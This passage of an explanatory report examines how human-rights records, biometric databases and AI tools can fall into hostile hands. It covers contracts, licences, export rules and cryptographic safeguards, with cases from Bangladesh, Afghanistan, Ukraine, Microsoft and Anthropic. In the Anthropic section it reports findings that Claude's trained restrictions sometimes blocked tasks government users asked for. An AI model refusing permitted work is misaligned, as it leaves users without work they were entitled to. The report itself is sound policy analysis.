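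By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced any of the refugees back to Myanmar, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm. However, all 21 of the approved refugees had gone into hiding in other camps, and an aid worker said camp leaders had tried and failed to force families onto buses in November 2018. One man on the lists learned that Myanmar also suspected him of belonging to an armed group, and he feared that his approval was a trap. Myanmar's army gained control of the refugees' data when it seized power in February 2021.

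UNHCR's guidelines say that it should not share individual case information with the authorities of a refugee's home country, but it gave Rohingya refugees' data to Bangladesh knowing that Bangladesh would pass it on to Myanmar. Bangladesh and Myanmar had agreed on repatriation in November 2017, two months before UNHCR signed its data-sharing agreement. Bangladesh therefore had a second purpose for the data, repatriation, from the start, so this was not function creep. Purpose limitation does little good when the dangerous use is already one of the purposes. UNHCR had a sincere reason to go along with it, since most Rohingya have no papers to prove that they come from Myanmar and may need such proof to go home.

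### Biometric systems in Afghanistan

Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six systems that companies had built for, or with help from, foreign governments and international bodies. The evidence that the Taliban could use the data after taking over Afghanistan in August 2021 varies a lot from system to system.

| System | What it held | Evidence of Taliban access |
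|---|---|---|
| National identity cards | Ethnicity, religion, profession and biometrics | A Taliban commander said his unit was tapping national databases |
| US military biometric system | Records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Fighters reportedly captured handheld scanners with some records stored on them |
| Afghan police and army biometric system | Fingerprints, iris scans and photographs | Unknown |
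| Police and army payroll | Addresses, relatives, character witnesses and biometrics | Conflicting accounts |
| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details about its staff | A former official said the Taliban seized equipment, which Human Rights Watch could not verify |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' addresses, families, cars and biometrics | Judges inferred it from searches and an arrest |

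The clearest account of attempted use comes from a former military commander whom the Taliban detained for 12 days that November. He said they took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with an American handheld device, and told him they would kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. His account is good evidence of how the Taliban wanted to use the data, but the device found no match, which suggests they had only part of it.

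A judge said that Taliban members went looking for her at her mother's house, whose address was "only in the Supreme Court system". They may have found it there, though neighbours and relatives also know where people live. Thompson, in *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan*, reports that sources with direct knowledge of the projects confirmed that the Taliban had gained access to databases. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* treats their access as less certain. Earlier, in 2016 and 2017, journalists reported that Taliban fighters were running biometric scans on bus passengers and executing those they identified as members of the security forces. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that the source of the data used in those checks is unclear.

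Some Afghans had seen the danger and lied when they registered. A deputy commander put himself down as a farmer on his identity-card application, and five judges hid their profession. But a false job in one database gives little protection if another database links the same fingerprints to the person's real job. According to posts in an online group for judges, the Taliban arrested a judge who was trying to renew his passport, and his fingerprints helped them identify him.

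The Afghan police payroll became more dangerous for the officers on it shortly before the Taliban took over. The UN Development Programme's original system, created in 2007, held names, ranks and bank details but no biometrics. Its American-funded replacement added fingerprints, iris scans and photographs in early 2021. A false name might have protected an officer from someone with the old payroll, but probably not from someone with the new one and a scanner.

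### How AI changes an old archive

Archives of testimony used to be protected partly because they were tedious to search. One officer would need about five years of eight-hour working days to watch 10,000 hours of video. Software can transcribe the same recordings, group them by voice and compare the faces with driving-licence photos in a small fraction of the time. A witness who agreed to an interview in 2010 was probably thinking of human viewers, and could hardly have consented to this kind of search.

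Custodians should therefore assess old records by what someone could do with them later. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had considered the shared data's format when assessing the risks. The lists drew on analog material such as thumbprint images. A scanner and matching software can make a clear thumbprint searchable, so the format gives little lasting protection.

The location of a photo or video is harder to hide than the faces in it. Raymond (2025), in *Testimony of Nathaniel A. Raymond*, told a US Senate subcommittee about a Yale analyst who in 2023 recognized the teal and yellow wallpaper behind a supposed Russian orphan from a Russian propaganda photo of a child. By checking other pictures, the team worked out that Russia was listing Ukrainian children on its adoption websites as Russian orphans. The analyst relied on memory, but image-search software could compare every background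 in an archive. Someone hunting witnesses could use it on interviews filmed in a safe house, even if the custodian had blurred every face.

### Yale's records of Ukrainian children

A custodian can also lose control of its records to a friendly government. In 2022 the State Department assigned the Yale lab to investigate reports that Russia was systematically taking children from occupied parts of Ukraine. Local officials had posted selfies with the children, and many of the photos included coordinates. In December 2024 the lab presented evidence to the UN Security Council that Russia had placed at least 314 children with families or listed them for adoption. KEYT, an American broadcaster, later cited a source who said the database contained the identities of more than 30,000 children.

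The lab had given up State Department money to warn independently about El Fasher, but its work on Ukraine still depended on the department's funding. That funding ended in February 2025, and the researchers lost access to the database, according to KEYT. NPR's *Trump admin. cuts funding for program that tracked Ukrainian children abducted* (2025) reported that more than 15 members of Congress had written to the secretary of state because they feared someone had permanently deleted the database. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Shutters Research Lab Tracking Stolen Ukrainian Children* (2025) warned that the cut might have compromised evidence of war crimes. Fox News reported that the State Department said the data was secure.

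The fear of deletion proved unfounded. The department restored the lab's funding for six weeks so that the records could go to Europol, the EU's police agency, and to Ukraine's government, then ended it again in June. Raymond told the Kyiv Post (*Left Alone*) that the lab had also published all the underlying data from the last transfer so that everyone, including the International Criminal Court, would have it. He didn't say whether the published data included children's names.

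There is no sign that anyone used these records against the children. But the funder could lock the researchers out of their own evidence, and if it had wanted to trade the records away in talks with Moscow, the lab might have been unable to stop it. Russia knows where it sent the children, but it may not know which ones investigators have identified, or that they identified some from the wallpaper in photographs. A leak could therefore prompt officials to take down photographs that investigators still need.

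Sending copies to several custodians reduces the chance of losing the records but increases the chance of a leak. If each of n custodians has a chance l of losing its copy and a chance k of leaking it, independently of the others, then:

chance that every copy is lost = lⁿ

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − k)ⁿ

Suppose each custodian independently has a 20% chance of losing its copy of the evidence and a 5% chance of leaking it. With three custodians, the chance of losing every copy falls to 0.8%, but the chance of at least one leak rises to about 14%. The added risk of a leak is probably worth accepting for evidence about officials' conduct, but much less so for witnesses' addresses. Splitting the decryption key among the custodians could lower that risk.

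The lab's money problems have continued. On 30 November 2026 it reported that Russia had moved at least 38,601 children to its own territory or to occupied Crimea, according to h.ua's *Yale HRL* (2026). Three days later, *Ukraine has returned 2,881 children Russia deported or forcibly transferred since 2022* (Stanovych, 2026) reported that the lab could run out of cash around Christmas. Raymond had given the Senate a similar warning a year earlier. In September, Raufoglu's *Yale Tracking Of Ukrainian Children Taken By Russia At Risk* reported that the lab had also been competing for part of a $25 million State Department programme, which the department decided to restructure. A custodian in this position should agree on who will take over its records while it still has staff to hand them over.

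### What institutional protections can stop

Each method institutions use to protect records works against only some threats. The table rates how well seven protections work against a court order to hand over records, a coup or other armed takeover, a change of funder, and an insider who copies files. The ratings are judgements based on these cases and on how each protection works, since nobody has tested the protections side by side.

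| Protection | Court order | Coup | Change of funder | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited mandate | Some: grounds to object | None | Weak if the funder sets the mandate | Weak |
| Separate collection and analysis | Some | Good if one part is out of reach | Weak | Good |
| Berkeley Protocol | Helps a group prepare | Helps a group prepare | Helps a group prepare | Some, through access rules |
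| UN or Red Cross immunity | Good | Weak | None | None |
| Storage abroad | Mixed | Good if no local copies remain | Depends on who controls the servers | None |
| Independent review board | Weak | None | Good only if it can block a transfer | Weak |
| Scheduled deletion | Good for records already deleted | Same | Same | Same |

**Limited mandates.** A mandate sets out what an institution may do with its records, which gives lawyers grounds to resist an order and staff a reason to refuse an improper request. But mandates tend to grow. The US military set up its biometric system in 2004 for people who might pose a security risk, and the Pentagon later aimed to collect data on 80% of Afghans, according to the journalist Annie Jacobsen, whom Human Rights Watch cites. A mandate also has to bind whoever receives the data, and UNHCR's duty to protect refugees did not bind Myanmar when it received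 their data.

**Separating collection from analysis.** One team can record witnesses' names and give the analysts only code numbers, so that a bribed analyst has no names to sell. A court with power over both teams can still order each to produce its half of the records. Afghanistan's identity-card system divided access by region, so each regional office could open only its own region's records. Authorised staff in Kabul could open all of them, and so could anyone who seized the ministry there. AI weakens separation further, because face-matching software can link two files that share no name or number.

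The Berkeley Protocol has no legal force, but a group that follows it sets its own rules before a threat appears. Its principles include collecting no more data than the investigation needs (data minimisation) and preserving evidence. These two principles conflict when an archive is in danger, and the group has to judge for itself whether to save the files or destroy them.

**Legal immunities.** The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes UN archives "inviolable" wherever they are. The International Criminal Court's rules treat the confidential information of the International Committee of the Red Cross as privileged, so the court cannot normally make the organisation disclose it. These protections are strong where courts respect them, but they did not help the Rohingya, because UNHCR shared the data by agreement. Most charities and university labs have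 no such immunity.

**Storage abroad.** Storing data abroad may have protected the Afghan police and army payroll. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the United States had removed the servers. An unnamed former official had told a journalist the opposite. Local copies undo this protection. Two members of the US military said the handheld scanners could each store several thousand profiles, including which American agency a person worked for.

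Staff who stay behind can also be forced to give up access. One judge said the Taliban had made his court administrator hand over his password to a database of criminal cases. A custodian that moves its servers abroad should therefore cut off local logins too, ideally before anyone has a reason to threaten the people who hold them. Storage abroad also exposes the records to another country's politics. Keeping the Yale files in the United States protected them from Russian troops, but an American budget decision locked the researchers out.

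**Independent review boards.** A board can refuse a bad data-sharing agreement if it sees the agreement in time and has the power to block it. UNHCR requires an impact assessment before transfers that may harm the people in its records. It told Human Rights Watch that it had done several risk assessments in Bangladesh but not a "full-fledged" one, and a former senior staff member said that such assessments generally don't happen. An independent evaluation discussed the link between registration and returns, but it came out in December 2018, six months after registration began. In Afghanistan, a 2015 technical review found security problems in the identity-card system, but the government kept using it. Human Rights Watch wants donors to require both independently supervised assessments before data collection starts and annual audits. This might work well, because a donor can withhold money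 from an agency that ignores its reviewers.

**Deletion schedules.** Deletion is the only protection in the table that works against all four threats, but it has to happen before the threat arises. Biometric Update's *Urgent call to erase biometric digital ID databases in Afghanistan* reports that in August 2021 campaigners published an open letter calling for the immediate shutdown and secure erasure of Afghan biometric systems wherever possible. By then the Taliban already controlled many of the buildings that housed them. Refugees can't change their fingerprints as they would a password, and Rahman warned in 2017, in *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, that biometric data from the Rohingya would be virtually impossible to get rid of once collected or shared.

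A deletion schedule can also destroy evidence people still need. The youngest child in the Yale lab's records was eight months old when Russia took the child, and won't turn 18 before 2039. Some of these children have new names and birth dates, so the lab's files may be one of the few ways they can find out who they are. A custodian could delete analysts' working notes and duplicate images much sooner than the records that link a child to a family.

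### What rights groups do in practice

Few rights groups seem to have worked through these choices for AI. CIVICUS received 293 responses to a survey of its member organisations, and also interviewed seven experts and held a focus group with eight organisations (*Introduction and Methodology*). CIVICUS's *Civil Society Deployment of AI* reports that 230 of the responding organisations used AI. Of these, 38% clearly said that they consider and try to address ethical and human-rights risks, and only 28% clearly said that a specific framework or set of guidelines guided their use.

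The 38% is a rough figure. CIVICUS doesn't report how many members it invited, and organisations with an interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. The figure also relies on groups' own descriptions, so it would miss those that take precautions but described them unclearly, and include those that exaggerated their care. The question also covered bias, misinformation and other concerns, so the answers don't measure how well groups protect records from a hostile government.

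CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* suggests the figure is low because most groups use AI only in limited ways and many lack the expertise and money to address the risks. Limited use is a fair excuse for a group that uses a chatbot to polish grant applications, but a weaker one for a group that uses AI to take meeting notes, as some do, because the notes may name witnesses.

Some of the precautions that groups described need few resources. Before giving an AI tool access to internal files, one focus-group participant asks whether a junior employee would get the same permissions. This is also a sensible protection against misuse by insiders, since anyone who can query the tool may be able to retrieve whatever it can read. The Jordan Open Source Association built Nuha, a model that detects online hate speech against women in Arabic dialects, and had its data collectors remove personal information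 from the posts by hand. As a result, Nuha's makers cannot follow repeat offenders as Umati's staff could, but police who seized the training data would find it much harder to use as a list of suspects.

Only 37 of the 293 respondents had experience developing their own AI tools. HURIDOCS, a non-profit that makes software for documenting abuses, has done more of this work than most. Its director, Ingleton, says in *AI for Human Rights* that more than 400 groups and projects use its open-source platform, Uwazi. The platform's machine-learning features can gather documents from several sources, translate them and identify the people, organisations, places and events they mention. Ingleton warns that relying on proprietary systems threatens groups' control of their data. A group that runs its own tools doesn't have to send testimony to a company that might receive a court order or change its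 terms.

Building the tool in-house doesn't make its results safer to hold. If software picks out every person and place in 5,000 witness statements, the resulting index could save a human-rights group's researchers months of reading, but it would save the same time for anyone who seized it. Publishing the code probably adds little to this danger, because free programs that find names in text already exist. The software can also help the group remove names before it shares a file, although a program that catches 95% of 10,000 mentions leaves 500 for someone to find by hand.

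HURIDOCS doesn't include every AI feature in every group's version of Uwazi, and Ingleton considers knowing when not to use AI to be part of innovation. A group whose witnesses still live under the government it is documenting has good reason to leave name extraction off until it can store the resulting index of names safely.

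## Observed enforcement of contracts, licences and export rules

A group that runs its own copy of Uwazi doesn't depend on a supplier's terms. Many rights groups, police forces and armies rent their software and storage instead, and the supplier's main protection against misuse is then the contract. For a contract to stop a harmful use, it has to forbid that use in words that fit what the customer is doing. The supplier then has to detect the breach and cut off access, and the customer must be unable to get a replacement elsewhere. These four steps multiply:

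chance that the contract stops the use = f × d × c × r

Here f is the chance that the terms clearly forbid the use, d that the supplier detects the breach, c that it then cuts the customer off, and r that the customer can't replace what it lost. Each of the last three is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If the values are 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the contract stops the use 2.7% of the time. Perfect drafting would raise this only to 3%, while tripling the chance of detection would raise it to 8.1%.

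The formula leaves out customers who obey the terms because they are honest or afraid of exposure, and these customers may be the majority. It also omits the benefit of delay, though a month without a surveillance system could matter a great deal to someone trying to leave a city.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In early 2025, Microsoft's employees and the public asked whether Israel's military was using the company's cloud service, Azure, to target people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) replied in May that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that the military had broken the terms of service. Microsoft also admitted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

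On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The newspaper's sources said the unit had collected the recordings through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. On 25 September Microsoft said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that it had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

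The contract did well on the first step because its wording was clear enough for a large company to act on it against a government customer, which is more than many acceptable-use clauses achieve. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company's terms forbid uses that facilitate the mass surveillance of civilian populations. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied, and left them disabled. Twitter and Dataminr, by comparison, denied that alerting police to protests was surveillance.

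Detection went much worse. The first review found nothing, and the second began because people who knew about the project had talked to journalists. The investigators relied on Microsoft's own business records, which showed the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. They never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft treats customers' content as private.

Such records are much more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. An agency that recorded a million three-minute phone calls every hour, at 2 kilobytes per second of sound, would store 360 gigabytes an hour. A security camera filming at half a megabyte per second produces 1.8 gigabytes an hour, so 200 cameras would fill the same space. A supplier that sees only the storage bill can't tell whether it is hosting a population's phone calls or footage from a few army bases. It could learn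 more from the combination of services, since a customer that also pays for bulk transcription and translation is probably not just storing security footage. But many lawful customers, including broadcasters, buy the same combination.

Microsoft could detect more misuse by reading what customers store, but rights groups also keep witness interviews on commercial clouds. A supplier that searched a military's files for intercepted calls could also search those interviews, and a court could order it to. In a message to staff quoted by Common Dreams, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review followed two principles: the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it protects its customers' privacy. Protecting customers' privacy makes the rule against mass surveillance hard to enforce, but abandoning that protection would probably hurt human-rights groups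 more than armies, which can afford their own data centres.

Microsoft's cut-off was quick by corporate standards, but it came 50 days after the Guardian's report, so the unit had public warning and time to copy its data. The cut-off was also narrow, since the ministry remained a customer for other software, cloud and AI services, including translation. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the decision "an important first step" and asked for a full review of Microsoft's business with Israeli authorities.

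The last step probably failed. Microsoft's summary cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. An Israeli official said the cut-off had done no operational damage. Officials have a reason to say this whether or not it's true, but it is plausible because storage is one of the easiest services to replace. The AI services may have been harder to replace, particularly if the unit had built its own programs around them. If the data did move, the people in the recordings gained little beyond the public exposure of the system, which came from the journalists.

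In May 2026 there were reports that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli business. EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that outsiders had to guess whether the firing was connected to the investigation. Shortly before, it had joined Amnesty International, Access Now and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. On 4 June the company announced that the inquiry was over and that it would tighten its controls on work with national security agencies (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, the Guardian). The published summary leaves out how much data the unit had stored and what it did with the recordings. According to the summary, Covington's factual findings hadn't changed since September.

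Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, regular reviews of its policies, and clearer guidance for employees. It also opened a channel for staff to report misuse of its technology anonymously, and said it would re-examine how it oversees employees with security clearances in some foreign markets. That re-examination may be more important than it sounds, because an employee cleared by a foreign government might know exactly what a project is for and be forbidden to tell headquarters. The anonymous channel is probably the most useful change, since people exposed this breach after the company's first review had missed it.

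### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Microsoft's customer had accepted its terms, but in a 2026 dispute the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to remove its own terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

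Judge Rita Lin found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't read what officials typed into Claude, and once the department had installed a model, the company couldn't alter it or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If the department had broken the ban on surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a newspaper, as Microsoft did.

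In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

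The department mainly argued that officials answerable to the president should decide which lawful operations to carry out. It cited a meeting where, by its account, Anthropic said officials would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called this kind of control a "veto power". The department also worried that a supplier hostile to its work might disable or alter a model during an operation.

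The argument about authority is fairly strong, since few people would want a software company to decide which wars a democracy may fight. Thayer (2026) makes a version of it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses. However, a clause that permits every lawful use protects people only as well as the law does. If an agency can lawfully buy location records on millions of people and have a model search them, the clause adds no protection. Anthropic's version of the clause would have added some protection for Americans, but none for a witness in Darfur or Gaza, because its ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans.

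The case for fearing sabotage is weaker, since Lin noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into installed models. The remaining concern is that a model may refuse a task because of how the company trained it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes only one such incident, in which a public-health agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Unlike a contract, a trained refusal stays with the model wherever it is used, though later retraining may remove it.

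At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the department needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

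The courts have split over the designations. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public views. She set aside the designation under one law and blocked both Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, and that the president and the secretary must balance the risks.

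On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department may keep Claude out of its information systems, and its contractors are not allowed to build Claude into them. Under Lin's ruling, other agencies may still use Claude, and contractors may do non-military business with Anthropic.

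### When the customer also makes the rules

Both rulings accept that the government can buy from another supplier, but they disagree about how much further it may go in penalising one that refuses. This disagreement matters a lot to companies that supply rights monitors. For example, a satellite firm might earn 1% of its income from human-rights groups and half from the defence ministry of a state that may also license its satellites. If the firm refuses the ministry a use, it may lose that half. If the ministry can also bar its other contractors from dealing with the firm, the firm may lose much of the rest.

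Anthropic could withstand the measures better than most companies. It estimated that, if reinstated, they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but it could afford to fight two lawsuits at once. Lin's final ruling came six months after Hegseth's announcement, though a preliminary order protected the company for most of that time. A small firm that makes speech-recognition software for Luganda might run out of money before it got such an order.

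A small supplier is safest declining the contract at the start, because the customer never comes to depend on it and has less reason to force it to continue. A supplier can also sell a version that lacks the dangerous function, or keep any one government's share of its income low. Speaking out is riskier. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had led to its punishment. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing, described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If suppliers draw that lesson, they will probably accept broad terms quietly and the public will never learn that they could have refused.

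None of these options stops a customer from replacing the supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. When one company refused, the customer went to a competitor, much as the theory of field-wide refusal predicts. A joint refusal by every leading supplier would be much harder to get around, but competition law may limit what rivals can agree to, and each would gain by selling anyway.

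Rothe and Shim's criticism of satellite activism implied that suppliers would cut off weak or distant governments more readily than their own. The Microsoft and Anthropic cases only partly fit this. Microsoft acted against the military of a close American ally, and Anthropic refused the American government. But Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry, and Anthropic's refusal brought a punishment that no distant government could have imposed. Both cases became famous because they were unusual, so they can't show how often suppliers quietly give in.

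### Who notices a breach

Four cases show different ways that suppliers learn about misuse. Two of them involve the Chinese social-media monitoring tool that OpenAI exposed in 2025.

| Supplier and user | Who noticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Journalists | People who knew about the project |
| OpenAI and the tool's developers | OpenAI | Requests the developers sent to ChatGPT |
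| Meta and the tool's developers | OpenAI | Code that referred to Meta's Llama model |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department | Nobody alleged surveillance in breach of the terms | Anthropic couldn't see the prompts |

OpenAI did best at enforcement because it could read users' requests, but a military agency handling secrets would be unlikely to use a hosted service that allowed this. Meta did worst, since it was a competitor that revealed somebody had built a surveillance tool on Llama. If the developers had not needed ChatGPT's help with their code, nobody outside the project might have known about the tool.

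A small supplier of monitoring tools could improve its chances of detecting misuse, without reading its customers' files, by requiring them to log their searches and let an outside auditor inspect a random sample. If 2% of searches are improper and the auditor checks 100, the chance of finding at least one improper search is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This assumes that the customer logs every search honestly and that the auditor can recognise an improper one. A search for a soldier's face and a search for a witness's face may look the same in a log, so the auditor would need to see the reason for each. The risk scores in the Pentagon's copy of Claude could have served a similar purpose if an inspector independent of the department had been allowed to read them.

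### Licences that travel with a model

A supplier that publishes a model's weights cannot cut off a user who misuses them by closing an account. Behavioural-use licences instead attach restrictions to the copy itself. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The open versions let anyone use, alter and share a model, even commercially, as long as they avoid a list of harmful uses. The BigScience research project released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was released later that year under a similar one, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M.

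Anyone who shares the model has to include the licence's restrictions in their agreement with the recipient and point them out. This also applies to fine-tuned versions and to new models trained to imitate the original. Suppose a human-rights group releases its roof finder under a RAIL licence that forbids using it to select targets for attack. A university adapts it to find tents and passes on the licence, and a mapping company then adapts the university's version. The company is still bound by the ban, although it has never dealt with the human-rights group.

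Suppose the company forgets to pass on the terms, and a defence ministry's contractor downloads its version. The contractor can argue that it never agreed to the terms. The group would reply that nobody may copy its model without a licence, so a contractor that rejects the terms is infringing copyright. That argument is strong for a novel or a computer program but less certain for weights, because a training process sets their values and copyright usually protects what people create. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the group may be able to sue only those who accepted the contract.

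Even a strong case may bring little remedy. A court can order the user to stop and award damages, but damages for misusing a free model are hard to calculate because its owner lost no sale. Usually only the licensor can sue, so the families whose tents the contractor found would depend on a charity being willing to pay for a lawsuit. Some RAIL licences also reserve a right to restrict a misused model remotely, but this can't work on a copy on a machine with no internet connection.

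A foreign ministry can ignore almost all of this. It runs the model in secret, so the licensor has no evidence. Its own courts are unlikely to stop it, and foreign courts often can't hear claims against a state's military activities. It doesn't need updates or support, so the licensor has nothing to withhold. Like a RAIL licence, Meta's terms for Llama bind later users and forbid uses such as espionage, but the Chinese tool's developers built on Llama anyway. In the formula, f may be close to 1 for such a user, but d is tiny and c is zero.

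These licences work better on users with something to lose. A listed company's lawyers will read the restrictions, and a website that hosts models can remove an adapted version whose description advertises a forbidden use. But careful users are also the most likely to be deterred by clumsy wording. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M forbids generating information for use in the administration of justice or law enforcement. The drafters' examples suggest they meant software that predicts who will commit a crime, but the clause, read literally, could also cover a war-crimes investigator preparing evidence for a court. A monitor who writes a licence should therefore name the harmful act, such as identifying witnesses or selecting people for attack, rather than ban a whole field of work.

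### The EU's export rules

Export licensing can stop a transfer before the customer has the tool, so it doesn't depend on catching misuse afterwards. The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and it counts sending software abroad electronically as an export. Its control list includes some surveillance products, which need a licence for almost any destination outside the EU. Among them is certain equipment for intercepting mobile phones, monitoring internet traffic and breaking into devices.

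The regulation also covers cyber-surveillance items that aren't on the list. It defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An unlisted item needs a licence if the national authority tells the exporter that it may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns through its own checks that an item is intended for such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

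Most rights-monitoring tools would probably fall outside this definition. The table includes a judgement for four of them, though a national authority would look at the details of each product.

| Tool | Would it count as a cyber-surveillance item? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roof finder for satellite images | Very unlikely | It looks for buildings and doesn't monitor people |
| Filter for topics on public radio | Unlikely | It searches open broadcasts and sorts them by subject |
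| Program that ranks social-media accounts by their posts | Possible | It analyses online data about people who may not expect it |
| Face search for large video archives | Possible | It can identify people without their knowledge |

The European Commission's 2024 guidance treats face recognition similarly. Software that analyses stored video can meet the definition, but the exporter still has to consider whether it was specially designed for covert surveillance. For the two tools marked "possible", a rights group could cite each tool's documentation, training data and intended users as evidence of another purpose. If the group sent either tool to a partner organisation with no sign of a link to repression, it would probably not need a licence, even if the tool met the definition.

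The EU's cyber-surveillance export rule covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance. This is reasonable for rights groups, but it leaves a gap for repurposed tools because the definition depends on what the designers intended, not on what a buyer does. A security service could buy a radio filter designed for malaria campaigns and fill it with the names of politicians. The exporter could know this and still have no duty under that rule. Other parts of the regulation could apply, since EU countries may restrict unlisted items on human-rights grounds, but only if a government chooses to act.

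Requiring exporters to report what their own checks reveal also gives careless ones an advantage, because a company that never asks why a ministry wants the software has less to report. A rights group should ask anyway and record the answer, which would help it refuse a later request or explain an earlier sale.

Publication is even harder to control. The regulation's control list exempts software that is already in the public domain, so people who give similar code away to everyone don't need the licence that a seller of a listed product may need. The exemption is useful because security researchers and charities depend on free code. It also reflects the limits of export control, which relies on a known buyer and an identifiable shipment. iHub published Umati's collection program from Nairobi on a public website, and a European authority would have had no jurisdiction to stop it and no buyer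 to investigate.

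## Formal guarantees from cryptography and data minimisation

Cryptography can limit what people learn even when nobody is watching them, which a contract cannot do. Data minimisation under the Berkeley Protocol relies on investigators' restraint, whereas a cryptographic design can keep some information from ever reaching them.

To prove a formal guarantee, designers write a threat model, which lists who might attack and what they can do. They define what an attacker must not learn, and usually show that anyone who learned it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice. The proof covers only the attackers in the threat model.

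### Searching without a shared index

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) has about 250 members in 84 countries. Many hold documents that would help a colleague elsewhere, but a central index would attract hackers, spies and court orders. *DatashareNetwork* (Lueks, Ledésert and colleagues, 2020) describes a search system designed for ICIJ in which each journalist's documents stay on her own computer. Human-rights groups that hold testimony about the same army have much the same problem.

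Software picks out the people, places and organisations in each document and converts each name into a number, x. Every journalist also has a secret number, s. For each name in document i, her computer calculates xˢ, scrambles it together with i, and publishes the result. Nobody without s can work out the scrambled value for a name and look it up. A search then takes four steps:

1. The person searching converts a name into x, picks a new secret number c, and posts xᶜ on a shared bulletin board.
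2. Each document owner's computer raises this to the power s and sends back the result.
3. The searcher removes c, which leaves xˢ.
4. She scrambles xˢ with each document number in turn and checks which results are on the owner's published list.

A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. Suppose "Kauda" becomes x = 4, the owner's secret is 3 and the searcher's secret is c = 5. The owner's list contains a scrambled form of 18, the remainder of 4³ = 64. The searcher sends 12, the remainder of 4⁵ = 1,024. The owner returns 3, the remainder of 12³ = 1,728. The searcher then raises 3 to the ninth power and gets 19,683, which leaves a remainder of 18 and matches. Nine undoes five here because the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps, and 5 × 9 is one more than a multiple of 11. The owner saw only 12, which could have stood for any name because the searcher chose c at random.

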